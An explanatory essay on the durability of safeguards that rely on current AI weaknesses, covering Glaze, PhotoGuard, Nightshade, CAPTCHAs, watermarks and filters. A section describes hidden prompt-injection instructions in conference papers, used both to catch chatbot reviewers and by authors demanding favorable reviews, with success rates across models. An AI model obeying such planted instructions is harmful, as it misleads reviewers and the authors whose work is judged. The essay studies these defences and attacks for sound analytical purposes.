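# How long safeguards that exploit the weaknesses of current AI models stay effective

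## What it means for a safeguard to depend on a model's weakness

Weakness-based safeguards are protections against artificial intelligence that work because current AI models fail at some task or can be fooled in some way. For example, a website may ask visitors to solve a puzzle that software cannot solve, or a painter may alter a picture in a way that people cannot see but that disrupts an image generator. Such safeguards may stop working as models improve, whereas a court order or a locked server keeps working even if models get better at interpreting images. Anyone who relies on a weakness-based safeguard therefore has to ask how long it will last.

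In March 2023, the Californian artist Karla Ortiz was finishing "Musa Victoriosa", an oil painting of a woman brandishing a laurel wreath (AFP, *Artist Karla Ortiz sees AI 'identity theft', not promise*, 2023). Before putting it online, she ran the image through Glaze, a free program that makes small changes to an image so that AI models misread its style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe the painting as the first artwork released publicly under the tool's protection. People who view the altered image still see her painting, but an image generator that trains on Glaze-treated files should learn some other style. If someone then asks it for a new picture in Ortiz's style, the result should not look like her work.

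Suppose several years pass. Ortiz can take the file off her own site, but she cannot change or delete the copies that strangers have saved. One of those strangers feeds an unchanged copy to a model that did not exist in 2023, with a different design and different training data. When the painting went online, nobody could have tested whether that model would pick up the false style or the real one.

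### How an invisible change misleads a model

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is normally three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current image AI, multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers to compute another list of numbers, called features. The features represent what was useful in training, such as shapes, textures, objects and style. Two photographs of the same cat should have similar features even if their pixels differ everywhere. The model then uses the features to do its task, such as naming the animal or repainting the scene.

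*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change people can hardly perceive can make a network misclassify an image. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation, which can be illustrated with a feature that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, where x is the list of n values and w the list of weights. Adding a small change η to the image changes the feature by w·η. If no value may move by more than ε, the feature rises most when every value moves by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. The feature then grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Because this growth increases with n even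 when ε stays the same, many tiny changes to a large image can add up to a large change in the feature.

A color image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values. A common limit is 8/255, which lets each value shift by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) applies this limit to face photographs, to keep face recognition systems from learning from them. Within this limit, a deliberate change can move the feature in the example by about 24,700 times the size of an average weight. If all the weights are of similar size, random noise of the same strength typically moves it by only about 28 times that size, nearly 900 times less, because the noise's ups and downs mostly cancel. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up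 in the same way.

For a real image generator, a program has to search for the right pattern. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, describe such a search for PhotoGuard, their tool against AI edits of personal photographs. It aims at latent diffusion models, generators that first compress an image with a component known as the encoder and then work on the compressed version. The simpler of PhotoGuard's two methods picks a target, for instance the features of a plain gray image, and looks for the change δ that solves

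minimize ‖E(x + δ) − z‖², with no entry of δ larger than ε,

where E is the encoder, x the photograph and z the features of the target. The search starts from no change at all. At each step the program measures how far the photograph's features are from the gray target, works out for every pixel value which direction would shorten that distance, moves the value by 2/255 in that direction, and cuts back anything that has gone past the limit, here 16/255. It does this 200 times. A person still sees two men watching tennis. The encoder's output is now much closer to what it would give for a gray image, and an editor that builds on that output has little of the photograph left to work with.

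The survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides such tools into those that target the encoder and those that target the denoiser, the part that turns noise into a picture step by step. Both kinds have to calculate their patterns using a model that already exists. A pattern calculated for one encoder may work poorly on another because the two have different weights.

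A perturbation made for one model often works to some degree on another. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation that fooled one network could also fool a second network trained on different images. This property, called transfer, is why people can hope to protect a picture against a model they have never had access to. But Salman and colleagues say that no perturbation will transfer perfectly and that theirs are not guaranteed to work against future models. On its project page for Glaze, the University of Chicago compares the tool's effect to ultraviolet light, a dimension of the picture that models detect and people do not. The comparison helps explain why people miss the perturbation, but it is a poorer guide to how long the protection lasts, because any suitable instrument can detect ultraviolet light, while a perturbation works only on models that resemble the one it was made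 with.

Theorists still study the underlying weakness, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which concerns a common type of image network. Future models may well have adversarial examples of their own, but that would not help Ortiz, whose painting carries a perturbation computed against an older model.

### Four families of safeguard

Protective perturbations, such as those made by Glaze and PhotoGuard, are small, usually invisible changes to an image or recording, computed to make AI models misread it. People use them against the copying of an artist's style, face recognition and faked edits of their photographs. They exploit the sensitivity of a model's features to small, well-chosen changes. Once a protected work is published, nobody can update its protection, because other people already have copies. The makers can improve the tool, but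 the improvement protects only works that haven't been published yet. This makes a protective perturbation a release-once safeguard. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) write in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that the defender gets "only one chance".

CAPTCHAs ("Completely Automated Public Turing tests to tell Computers and Humans Apart") are puzzles that websites set to keep out automated programs. An early one, EZ-Gimpy, showed a distorted word from a list of 850 common English words and asked the user to type it. It depended on a weakness in the text-recognition software of the time, which could not read warped letters that people read easily. According to a history of these puzzles on a Rutgers University site, EZ-Gimpy became popular at Yahoo, which had a problem with programs that opened accounts automatically. The website has full control over this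 kind of safeguard because it serves each puzzle fresh and can switch to another kind at any time.

A watermark here is a hidden signal in an AI model's output that lets a detector recognize a picture or text as machine-made. It depends on a weakness in the tools used to remove it. The defender counts on those tools either leaving enough of the signal for the detector or visibly spoiling the picture. Pleimling and colleagues treat image watermarks as close relatives of protective perturbations, since both are faint patterns that a good enough removal tool might erase. The generator's owner can update the detector and put a new watermark into future pictures, but existing pictures keep the old one.

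Filters screen a model's inputs and outputs. In commercial image editors, according to *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar et al., 2026), a moderation model scores the uploaded picture and then the edited one, and the service blocks the result if either score is too high. A filter works until people who want forbidden output can find a request that passes the screen and still gets them what they want, using whatever AI tools they have for finding loopholes. The company runs the filter on its own machines, so it can replace the filter at any time, and the new version applies to every user's next request.

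The families can overlap. MIRAGE is a protective perturbation, but it targets the moderation filter instead of the generator. It makes the filter mistake an innocent photograph for forbidden material, so the image editor refuses to edit it. The photograph's owner is relying on a flaw that another party can fix and has good reason to fix, since a filter that rejects innocent pictures annoys paying customers.

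### How long a safeguard lasts, and how long it has to

A safeguard's lifetime, as used here, runs from its release to the first public demonstration that an available model or method defeats it at a stated success rate. Its required duration is how long it has to hold to do its job. A login puzzle has to hold for only a few seconds each time it is used. If software learns to solve it next year, the website will need a new puzzle by then, but earlier logins will be unaffected. A published painting may need protection for decades. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognize the same person at 30, so protection for photographs of faces has to last at least ten years. Required durations differ even among artists. More than 81% of the artists whom Shan and colleagues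 surveyed said that their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old style, so a few years of protection might give them most of what they want.

A safeguard can stop working when someone uses knowledge of it to design an attack, known as an adaptive attack. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain how this works against tools that perturb photographs of faces. The tools are public, so an attacker can run many ordinary photographs through one and train a model on the before-and-after pairs to compute similar features for both versions.

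It can also end through obsolescence, when a later, general-purpose model is unaffected by the safeguard or undoes it, though nobody designed the model to do so. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe an "oblivious" trainer who saves pictures from the web, waits for a better face recognition model and applies it to the old files, without knowing anything about the protection on them. Pleimling and colleagues consider someone who asks an ordinary image model to denoise a protected picture. Purification, which removes the perturbation from a picture and keeps the content, can fall under either heading, depending on whether someone built the tool with the safeguard in mind.

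The two call for different remedies. Secrecy can slow down an adaptive attacker, which is why the Glaze team at the University of Chicago gives the program away but keeps its code closed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider a tool that uses secret randomness for each user, so that learning to defeat one person's perturbations would not help with another's. They call designing such a tool an open problem, and add that it would still be vulnerable to a trainer who waits for better models. An attacker can always try new methods against a safeguard that can't be changed after release.

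Measured lifetimes need some care. They are upper bounds on how long a safeguard was really sound, because someone may have broken it earlier and kept quiet, or could have broken it earlier and never tried. Glaze came out in March 2023, and the attack by Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, became public in June 2024, which makes fifteen months. But they had only combined image-processing techniques that already existed when Glaze and similar tools first appeared, and they believe that even low-skilled forgers could have got around the tools from the start. If that is right, the true figure for that version of Glaze is close to zero. (The error can run the other way for practical purposes. A published attack may take a while to reach the people whom the safeguard was deterring.)

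How long a safeguard lasted also depends on what counts as defeating it. IMPRESS, an earlier method for removing protection from art, appeared in late 2023. The Glaze team disputed its evaluation, which relied on automated scores instead of human judges, and pointed to its poor performance on contemporary artists. The first version of Glaze therefore lasted roughly nine months if IMPRESS counts as a defeat, and roughly fifteen if it doesn't. For CAPTCHAs, the choice of success rate can matter even more. A program that solves only one puzzle in twenty can still be a threat to a website that doesn't limit attempts, because trying twenty times takes almost no effort.

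Few of the people who build or attack these safeguards expect today's versions to last indefinitely, but they disagree about what follows from that. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that such safeguards expire and meanwhile mislead their users, who may publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Shan and colleagues concede that Glaze is not future-proof but think temporary protection is still worth having while law and regulation catch up. Others look for a weakness or a secret that lasts. Salman and colleagues, for example, propose that developers train future models to remain vulnerable to today's perturbations.

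## The case that these safeguards expire and mislead their users

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues studied Fawkes and LowKey, two free tools that perturb photographs before people post them. A face recognition system trained on the perturbed photographs should then fail to recognize the person in an ordinary one. The researchers conclude that no tool of this kind can protect anyone's privacy, and Hönig and colleagues later reached much the same conclusion about tools for artists. Both groups beat the tools in experiments, but their main argument is about the order in which the two sides move, and it would apply even to a tool that nobody had beaten yet.

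### Why moving last matters

The argument has four premises:

- Once a protected picture is online, its owner can't change the protection on copies that other people have saved.
- Anyone with a copy can keep it until a model appears that the protection doesn't fool.
- Such a model will probably appear, because the makers of the protection could only test it on models that existed at the time.
- The picture will still be worth exploiting when that happens.

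If all four are true, the protection has to beat every future model, while the other side needs to succeed only once.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game with rounds. In each round a user posts newly perturbed photographs, and the trainer of a face recognition system adds them to the photographs from earlier rounds. If the trainer discovers a method in round five that the perturbations from the first four rounds can't fool, the trainer can build a model from those older photographs alone and ignore everything the user posts afterwards. Faces change slowly, so the model will still recognize the user in a new picture from a security camera, even if the user switches to a better tool in round six. For this reason the researchers deny that this is an "arms race", in which a side that has fallen behind can catch up with a new weapon.

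Artists have the same problem. After Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze team about their attack, the team released version 2.1, which resists it. The update does not protect pictures already published under earlier versions, and a forger who has those pictures can more easily copy the artist despite the new protection.

To make use of an old photograph, a model only has to resist the perturbation already on it. This is much easier than resisting every adversarial example, which no model can yet do. CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, is vulnerable to adversarial examples, yet a version that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted to faces resisted the perturbations from both tools.

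The advantage goes to whichever side acts second. Someone who alters their appearance to fool a camera can adapt to the model its operator has already chosen, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this kind of evasion favors the person hiding.

### How fast the odds run down

A protection that must withstand every future model can become unreliable quickly, even if each generation of models is unlikely to break it. In a hypothetical case where each generation has a 30% chance of breaking the protection and three generations appear each year, the chance that it lasts two years is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The chance that it lasts ten years, as a photograph of a face may need, is 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000. For the protection to have a 50% chance of lasting ten years, the chance of a break would have to be about 2.3% per generation.

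This calculation assumes that every new generation of models has the same chance of defeating the protection, which is doubtful. Later models tend to differ more from those the perturbation was computed against, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that perturbations made for 2015 image classifiers had almost no effect on much later ones. Suppose instead that the chance rises in equal steps from 5% to 55% over the six generations, still averaging 30%. The protection then has a 61% chance of surviving the first year, compared with 34% in the original example, but only about a 10% chance of surviving both years. A rising chance therefore makes the protection more likely to last one year but less likely to last ten.

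The calculation also assumes that the generations are independent, which probably makes it too pessimistic. New models often share a design or training data with old ones, so a protection that works against one is more likely to work against the others. For LowKey, how much a model differed from older ones seems to have mattered more than when it came out. LowKey still worked against MagFace, a face recognition model released two months later, but failed against the adapted CLIP, whose original version came out in the same month as LowKey.

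If half of all protections faced a 10% chance of a break in each generation and the other half faced 50%, the average would still be 30%, but about 27% of protections would survive two years and 2% would survive ten. Nearly all of those that survived the first two years would come from the lower-risk half. Reasonable changes to the assumptions can therefore more than double the 12% figure, so it is not a forecast. It also leaves out adaptive attacks, which could break a protection in its first week.

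### When protection changes what people publish

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that when a protection fails, people who published only because they trusted it end up with less privacy than if it had never existed. Hönig and colleagues make the same point about artists who release work they would otherwise have held back.

Users also have little chance of noticing the failure. A company that trains a face recognition model can usually test the protection, since the tool is public, but it has no reason to let the people in its pictures test the model. Artists can't check how vulnerable they are either, and Hönig and colleagues found that protection varied widely from one artist to another. Even a perfect tool would come too late for many people because, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out, a trainer could collect pictures from before the first such tools existed and match new photographs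 against those.

The harm depends on how many people publish pictures only because they have the tool. Let s be the share of users who would otherwise have kept their pictures private, and q the probability that the protection still works at some later date. At that date, users who would have published anyway and are still protected make up a share q(1 − s) of all users. Those who published because of the tool and are now exposed make up a share s(1 − q). The second group is larger when s is greater than q. In the example above, q is 12% after two years, so the tool would have exposed more people than it was still protecting if more than 12% of its users would otherwise have published nothing.

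This counts only who is exposed at the end, ignoring the two years of partial protection and whatever people gained from publishing, which for a working artist may be most of their income. Neither research group surveyed users to estimate s, so the argument shows only how a tool could do net harm, not that Fawkes or Glaze has done so. It is strongest for private individuals with few pictures online, and weak for professional artists who have to show their work to get hired.

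### Developers are trying to remove the weakness

General improvements in AI models can make a safeguard ineffective, but developers sometimes work directly on removing the weakness it depends on. A trap for peer reviewers is one example of such a safeguard.

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers submit a chatbot's review as their own. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, proposed hiding an instruction in the paper's PDF, for instance in white text on the white page. Human readers don't see the instruction, which tells the chatbot to start its review with an invented citation. The organizers pick the citation at random from about 110,000 possibilities, so a review that contains it almost certainly came from a chatbot. With the models of that time, the citation appeared in 98.6% of chatbot-written reviews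 on average.

Chatbots often fail to distinguish text they should read from instructions they should follow, and the trap relies on this weakness. Exploiting it through a document or web page is called indirect prompt injection.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the trap in 2026, with two random phrases per paper instead of a citation. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They had submitted 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total. The conference rejected 497 papers because the authors assigned to review in return for submitting them were among those caught. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models had followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time.

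The trap probably missed a good deal of chatbot use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of the reviewers under ICML's no-AI rule admitted to using a chatbot. But that figure covers any use, including help with wording, which the trap was unlikely to catch.

Developers have strong reasons to fix this weakness. An assistant that obeys any text it reads is dangerous to use on email or the web, where strangers can plant instructions. Dishonest authors exploit the same flaw in peer review. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with a request for a good review hidden in a graph, in tiny letters that matched the graph's color. A chatbot trained to ignore this request may ignore the organizers' instruction too. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues,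 2026) describes an ordinary security measure in which an AI reviewing system finds hidden passages by comparing the visible page with the text in the file. If the system then deletes those passages, it also deletes the organizers' instruction.

There is already some evidence that these safeguards expire. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of hiding instructions in papers so that AI-written reviews would contain a planted phrase. When ChatGPT moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the average share of reviews containing the phrase fell from 57% to 39%. For the researchers' own best method, which puts invisible text directly beneath the paper's real lines, the share fell from 100% to 42%. The chatbot's answers showed that the newer model was flagging the hidden text as malicious.

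*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested hidden demands for a positive review in papers that each model had first scored below 8. For papers from one 2023 conference, the demand raised the score in 92% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, 10% with GPT-5-mini and 8% with GPT-5.4-mini. The decline was smaller for a 2025 conference, from 26% to 9%. A demand for undeserved praise is easier to recognize as an attack than a request to include a harmless phrase, so traps that use a harmless phrase may be failing more slowly than these results suggest.

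Other companies' models have changed much less. On the same 2023 papers, the demand worked in 76% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73% with Gemini 3 Flash. Ma and colleagues' best method worked slightly better on the newer of two Alibaba models. So developers are removing the weakness unevenly, and the trap still catches people whose chatbot has it.

Unlike a protected painting, the trap only has to work for a single review period, and a reviewer with a deadline can't wait for next year's models. The organizers can also hide new instructions each time, so the argument from moving last has little force here. The threat to the trap is that each year's chatbots may be harder to fool.

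The record of hidden prompts so far gives the pessimists less support than one might expect. Agarwal and colleagues say their trap was easy to get around and the method was public for nearly the whole review period, yet it caught hundreds of people. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, later used hidden prompts too. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found them after converting papers to Word files, and at first rejected a paper because he blamed its authors for the prompt. The organizers declined to discuss the prompts in detail because they feared doing so would make them less effective. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, still calls the approach "viable and feasible". Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence of how reviewers adapt once they know about such measures.

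### Where the other views disagree

Owners of CAPTCHAs and filters can replace them, so the premise that the defender commits only once doesn't hold for these safeguards. No single version has to stay effective through thirty generations of models.

People who look for a lasting weakness or secret accept that the defender may have to commit, but deny that each new generation of models brings a substantial new risk. Their view holds only if the risk shrinks quickly. If it starts at 30% and halves with every generation, the safeguard's probability of survival levels off at about 51%. The risk might shrink this quickly if the safeguard relies on a secret that better models don't help anyone guess. It might also do so if developers keep future models vulnerable to today's perturbations, as Salman and colleagues propose, though developers would have to preserve a flaw on purpose.

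Shan and colleagues mostly dispute the premise that protection must last to be useful, partly because even temporary protection makes copying more expensive while it lasts. An artist who publishes knowing that Glaze is not future-proof has taken a risk but has not been misled.

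## The case that temporary protection is worth having

People rely on many security measures that they expect attackers to get around eventually. In a note on Hönig and colleagues' attack, the Glaze team at the University of Chicago cites virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, and argues that a tool can prevent a lot of harm before somebody breaks it. The team describes its critics as believing that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all", but Hönig and colleagues made a narrower point about work that artists would have held back without Glaze. Both sides accept that Glaze can fail, and disagree mainly about what artists would have done without it and how much it hinders forgers in the meantime.

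### What the makers of Glaze promised

Before Glaze, according to Shan and colleagues, most artists could either do nothing about AI mimicry or stop sharing their work online, which would cripple their main way of finding customers. The researchers offered Glaze as a third option and warned users on the download page, on Twitter and by email that it was not a permanent solution. In ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, Shawn Shan, the project's lead student, warns artists not to "blindly trust" such tools. Renato Roldan, a storyboard artist interviewed for the same article, seems to have heeded this warning. He uses Glaze but still hesitates to post as much as he used to.

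Glaze's makers were less cautious about how well it worked at the time. Shan and colleagues reported that it disrupted mimicry more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against the countermeasures they tried. The University of Chicago's Glaze page tells artists that compressing a picture, resizing it or adding noise won't break the protection. The same page lists a known attack called the "noisy upscaler", which adds noise to a picture and then enlarges it with an AI model. An artist who read the makers' warnings would have known that Glaze might fail in a few years, but probably not that a forger might already be able to get around it.

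### What it costs to get past a safeguard

Salman and colleagues think malicious image editing can't be eliminated completely, so they set out to "alter the economics" of it. Ben Zhao, who leads the Glaze project, likewise says in Marketplace's *The “poison pill” that protects artists’ work from AI scraping* (2024) that the point of security is "to raise the price for the other side".

A simple model shows when a higher price should deter someone. Suppose an attacker gains V from each protected item, which might be a picture or a website account. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, so one success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs c/p. Building or learning the attack costs F, which the attacker pays once and can spread over N items. Misuse then pays when

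V > c/p + F/N.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool for removing protective perturbations costs 10,000 dollars to build. That is 100 dollars an image if the forger uses it on 100 images, and 1 dollar an image over 10,000. A general image editor has almost no fixed cost, because the forger can use one that already exists. If each attempt with either tool costs 10 cents and works half the time, this adds 20 cents per successful image on average.

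| Images processed | Cost per image, purpose-built tool | Cost per image, general editor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000.20 | $0.20 |
| 100 | $100.20 | $0.20 |
| 10,000 | $1.20 | $0.20 |

A protection that forces each forger to build a special tool is a serious obstacle to small-scale forgery. The obstacle almost disappears if a general-purpose editor can undo the protection, as Pleimling and colleagues say off-the-shelf models can.

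A protection can also raise the price by making more attempts fail, but this does little when attempts are cheap. Cutting the success rate from 100% to 10% raises the cost of a usable picture from 10 cents to a dollar, which wouldn't stop someone who hopes to take a 200-dollar commission. (This assumes that the forger can recognize a failure and try again without risk. That is realistic for someone working on their own computer, but less so for someone attacking a website that bans accounts after a few failures.)

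Copying an artist's style seems to take little time or equipment. Shan and colleagues found that a model could be trained to do it in about 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card, with as few as 20 pictures. Spawning, in *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, reported getting past an early version of Glaze in less than an hour. That report is weak evidence by itself, because Spawning runs a competing opt-out scheme and Shan and colleagues said they had seen no successful attack in the first three months. But Hönig and colleagues' best method for getting past protection also needed only existing tools. Once anyone publishes a method like this, everyone else is spared almost all the work of developing one.

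### Why scrapers and impersonators respond differently

In early 2024, Zhao's team released Nightshade, which alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns the wrong associations. Someone who asks the model for a cow might get a 1960s Ford Bronco. According to The Week's *Nightshade*, Zhao compares this to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. Hot sauce is a good deterrent if the thief would be happy with any lunch, and a company that scrapes billions of pictures is in roughly that position because it can use other pictures.

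For a bulk scraper, V is tiny because one picture makes almost no difference to the finished model, and N is so large that even an expensive attack costs very little per image. The running cost therefore matters most. Shan and colleagues describe a training dataset of 5 billion images, so every extra cent per image adds 50 million dollars. Zhao told Marketplace that Nightshade's goal is not necessarily to break models but to make unlicensed data so expensive that companies start thinking about licensing. Shan told The Markup (2023) that his team had made the poisoned pictures very hard to separate from good ones, which would give companies and artists a reason to work together. Plagiarism Today's *Poisoning the AI Well* points out that artists also have an advantage, since checking billions of images takes far more work than poisoning a few.

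Licensing becomes the cheaper option, however, only if the poison adds more to the cost of each scraped image than a license would. Suppose a license cost 10 cents an image and a detector could check an image for a hundredth of a cent. Licensing 5 billion images would cost $500 million, while checking them would cost $500,000. Good detectors already exist. The University of Cambridge reports that one called LightShed recognized images poisoned with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy.

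A company that detects poisoned pictures and leaves them out of its training data has done what the artists wanted. But LightShed can also remove the poison, which would let the company use the pictures. Plagiarism Today argues that even an easily detected Nightshade mark would still be a clear opt-out, and that using the picture anyway could raise serious legal questions. If so, Nightshade might remain useful as a legal notice after it has stopped working as a poison, though a company willing to ignore the law could ignore the notice too.

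An impersonator wants a particular artist's style or a particular person's face, and can't substitute someone else's. Each success may be worth a lot, but the impersonator needs only a few, so a large fixed cost is a deterrent while a few extra cents per attempt make no difference. The impersonator can also try several methods on the same picture. When Hönig and colleagues picked the best result from four methods each time, human judges rated the copies at least as highly as copies made from unprotected art.

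Glaze was designed to stop this kind of person. Zhao told VentureBeat that the second version focused on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that users can train further on an artist's work, because it was by far the most common tool for mimicry. He saw no easy way to copy an artist with the closed models that OpenAI, Adobe and Google offered at the time. Focusing on Stable Diffusion was reasonable then, but commercial tools have since become much more flexible. Nasery and colleagues describe current systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI that let anyone upload any picture and change it by typing a request. A forger who once needed twenty pictures and some technical skill may now need far fewer pictures and much less skill.

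A cheap safeguard can also be worth using even if it prevents only a little harm. Glaze is free for artists, and research grants pay for the servers behind its web version. It lowers image quality, but more than 92% of the artists surveyed by Shan and colleagues were willing to post pictures altered at the strength used in the experiments. Protection against commercial image editors can be much more expensive. Nasery and colleagues rejected one approach because it would cost over 50 dollars an image, which few people would pay to protect a holiday photograph.

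### Friction on websites

People make a similar case for CAPTCHAs. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic. Visitors get a task that is easy for a person but expensive for software, so anyone who opens accounts or copies pages in bulk has to pay for it each time. The puzzle works as long as solving it costs more than the misuse earns, even if software can solve it.

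Paying to have CAPTCHAs solved has become very cheap. Rijo reports that 2Captcha, a commercial service, charges between 50 cents and a dollar per thousand ordinary image puzzles, and up to 2.99 dollars per thousand for a widely used Google version. The service uses automated recognition, with human workers as a fallback. At about 0.3 cents per puzzle, a CAPTCHA can still make spam unprofitable if each message earns a hundredth of a cent, but it won't deter someone who resells concert tickets at a 50-dollar profit.

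Friction also affects the people it is supposed to let through. According to Rijo, the internet company Cloudflare found that visitors spent an average of 32 seconds on a challenge before it introduced a faster replacement. At 15 dollars an hour, that time is worth about 13 cents per visitor, more than forty times what a bot operator would pay 2Captcha to solve the Google puzzle. A website may still benefit from showing the puzzle only to suspicious visitors, but the puzzle now costs each person who sees it more than it costs a bot operator.

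Some websites now slow scrapers directly by using up their computing time. Anubis, a program released in 2025, makes a visitor's browser search for a number that meets a mathematical condition before the page will load. Better image recognition doesn't shorten this search, so Anubis doesn't rely on a weakness of AI models. This suggests that people who mainly want to slow scrapers down can sometimes do so without relying on what AI can't do, although a heavy scraper may have more computing time available than a visitor with an old phone.

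### What the extra time is for

Shan and colleagues want Glaze to fill the gap until law and regulation catch up. *My Art My Choice* (2023) likewise presents its program as an "interim AI tool" because regulation was not yet mature enough to protect creative rights. On this view, a safeguard only needs to last until something better replaces it, which could be a much shorter time than the life of a painting.

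The law has been slow, however. Karla Ortiz and two other artists sued several AI companies in January 2023, two months before Glaze came out. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) described the case as still pending in March 2025, nine months after Hönig and colleagues published their attack, so the first version of Glaze did not last until the lawsuit was resolved.

The Glaze team told ABC News that regulation might change how large companies behave, while smaller AI developers outside the United States might not follow suit, and that the tools would still be useful against them. But if a developer will never obey the law, the protection has to last indefinitely. Buying time therefore makes most sense against large companies, which courts and regulators can reach, and less sense against anonymous forgers, who are the people most likely to train a model on one artist's work.

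Shan describes the tools as "leverage", which avoids some of this difficulty. A company that has to check its data for poison may be more willing to negotiate, even if it expects to solve the problem next year. For this purpose, the poison only has to be enough of a nuisance during the negotiations.

### Exposure that cannot be undone

The main objection remains that artists can't restore the protection on copies other people have saved. The Glaze team says artists will "re-glaze their images as needed", but Hönig and colleagues point out that an internet archive may still hold the earlier version.

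A picture posted without protection is exposed from the first day. If an artist was going to post a painting anyway, and Glaze fails after fifteen months, the artist ends up as exposed as they would have been without it. Any copying Glaze prevented in those months is a gain, and the only loss is some image quality. The later exposure is permanent, but it would have been permanent without Glaze too.

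How much temporary protection helps depends on when copying does its harm. If the harm is spread evenly over thirty years, fifteen months of protection prevents about 4% of it. If the harm halves every two years, perhaps because the artist's style moves on, fifteen months prevents about 35%. An illustrator competing for this year's commissions therefore has much more to gain from temporary protection than someone who wants to stay unrecognizable to cameras. Both figures assume that the protection worked for the full fifteen months, and they shrink toward zero if forgers could get around it from the start.

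Established artists may have less to gain from temporary protection and less to lose when it fails. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can copy these artists' styles from pictures collected before Glaze existed. They also report that 87.2% of surveyed artists rated the protection as successful when only a quarter of an artist's pictures had it. In that test, though, the forger trained on the protected and unprotected pictures together. A forger who sorted the pictures by date and trained only on twenty old ones would avoid Glaze entirely.

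The reply doesn't work for pictures that artists post only because they trust the tool. Shan and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how many artists this might affect. More than 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to reduce or remove it because of AI mimicry. If Glaze persuaded a quarter of that group to keep everything online, about 13% of the artists who post would have pictures online that they'd otherwise have withheld. With a 30% risk of failure in each of six model generations, the tool would leave slightly more artists newly exposed than still protected after two years. This probably overstates the problem, since many of those artists planned to post less rather than stop altogether.

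Artists also benefit from posting their work online. Of those who expected to post less, 55% thought that doing so would significantly affect their careers. One expert told Fast Company Middle East, "It's not practical to say, 'Don't put your work online,'" because artists' livelihoods depend on being there. An artist who would otherwise have had to find another job might accept a good deal of later copying in exchange for fifteen months of commissions. But artists can only make that trade sensibly if they know that the copying might start right away.

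## The case for building on a weakness or a secret that lasts

Artists wouldn't have to make that trade if their protection never expired. Researchers have looked for longer-lasting protection in problems that stay hard for AI, secret keys like those used in cryptography, and agreements with the companies that build the models.

### Puzzles that rest on unsolved AI problems

Cryptographers usually can't prove that nobody will ever break a code, so they choose a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve efficiently, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, and try to prove that anyone who broke the code could also solve the problem. In their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues proposed doing the same with problems in AI. Under their definition, a puzzle counts as a CAPTCHA only if most people can pass it and any program that passes it could be used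 to solve a hard AI problem. They call a problem hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that writing one would be difficult.

One of their puzzles, MATCHA, shows a picture next to a distorted picture and asks whether both come from the same original. Suppose someone writes a program that is good at this. To identify an unknown distorted picture, they can run the program on it together with every picture in the database, collect the pictures that the program accepts as matches, and choose one of those at random. If the program passes MATCHA with probability η and the database holds N pictures, this procedure finds the right original with a probability of at least

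η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

With 1,000 pictures, a program that passes the test 99.9% of the time gives a solver that is right at least a third of the time. If the program passes 99% of the time, the guarantee drops to about 5%, which is far better than guessing but a weak solution to the AI problem. Either program would get past a website's test almost every time.

Von Ahn and colleagues call basing a puzzle on an unsolved AI problem a "win-win situation". Either programs can't solve the puzzle and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or somebody writes a program that can and so solves a useful AI problem. For example, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word puzzle about 80% of the time, and said their method was significant progress in text recognition generally.

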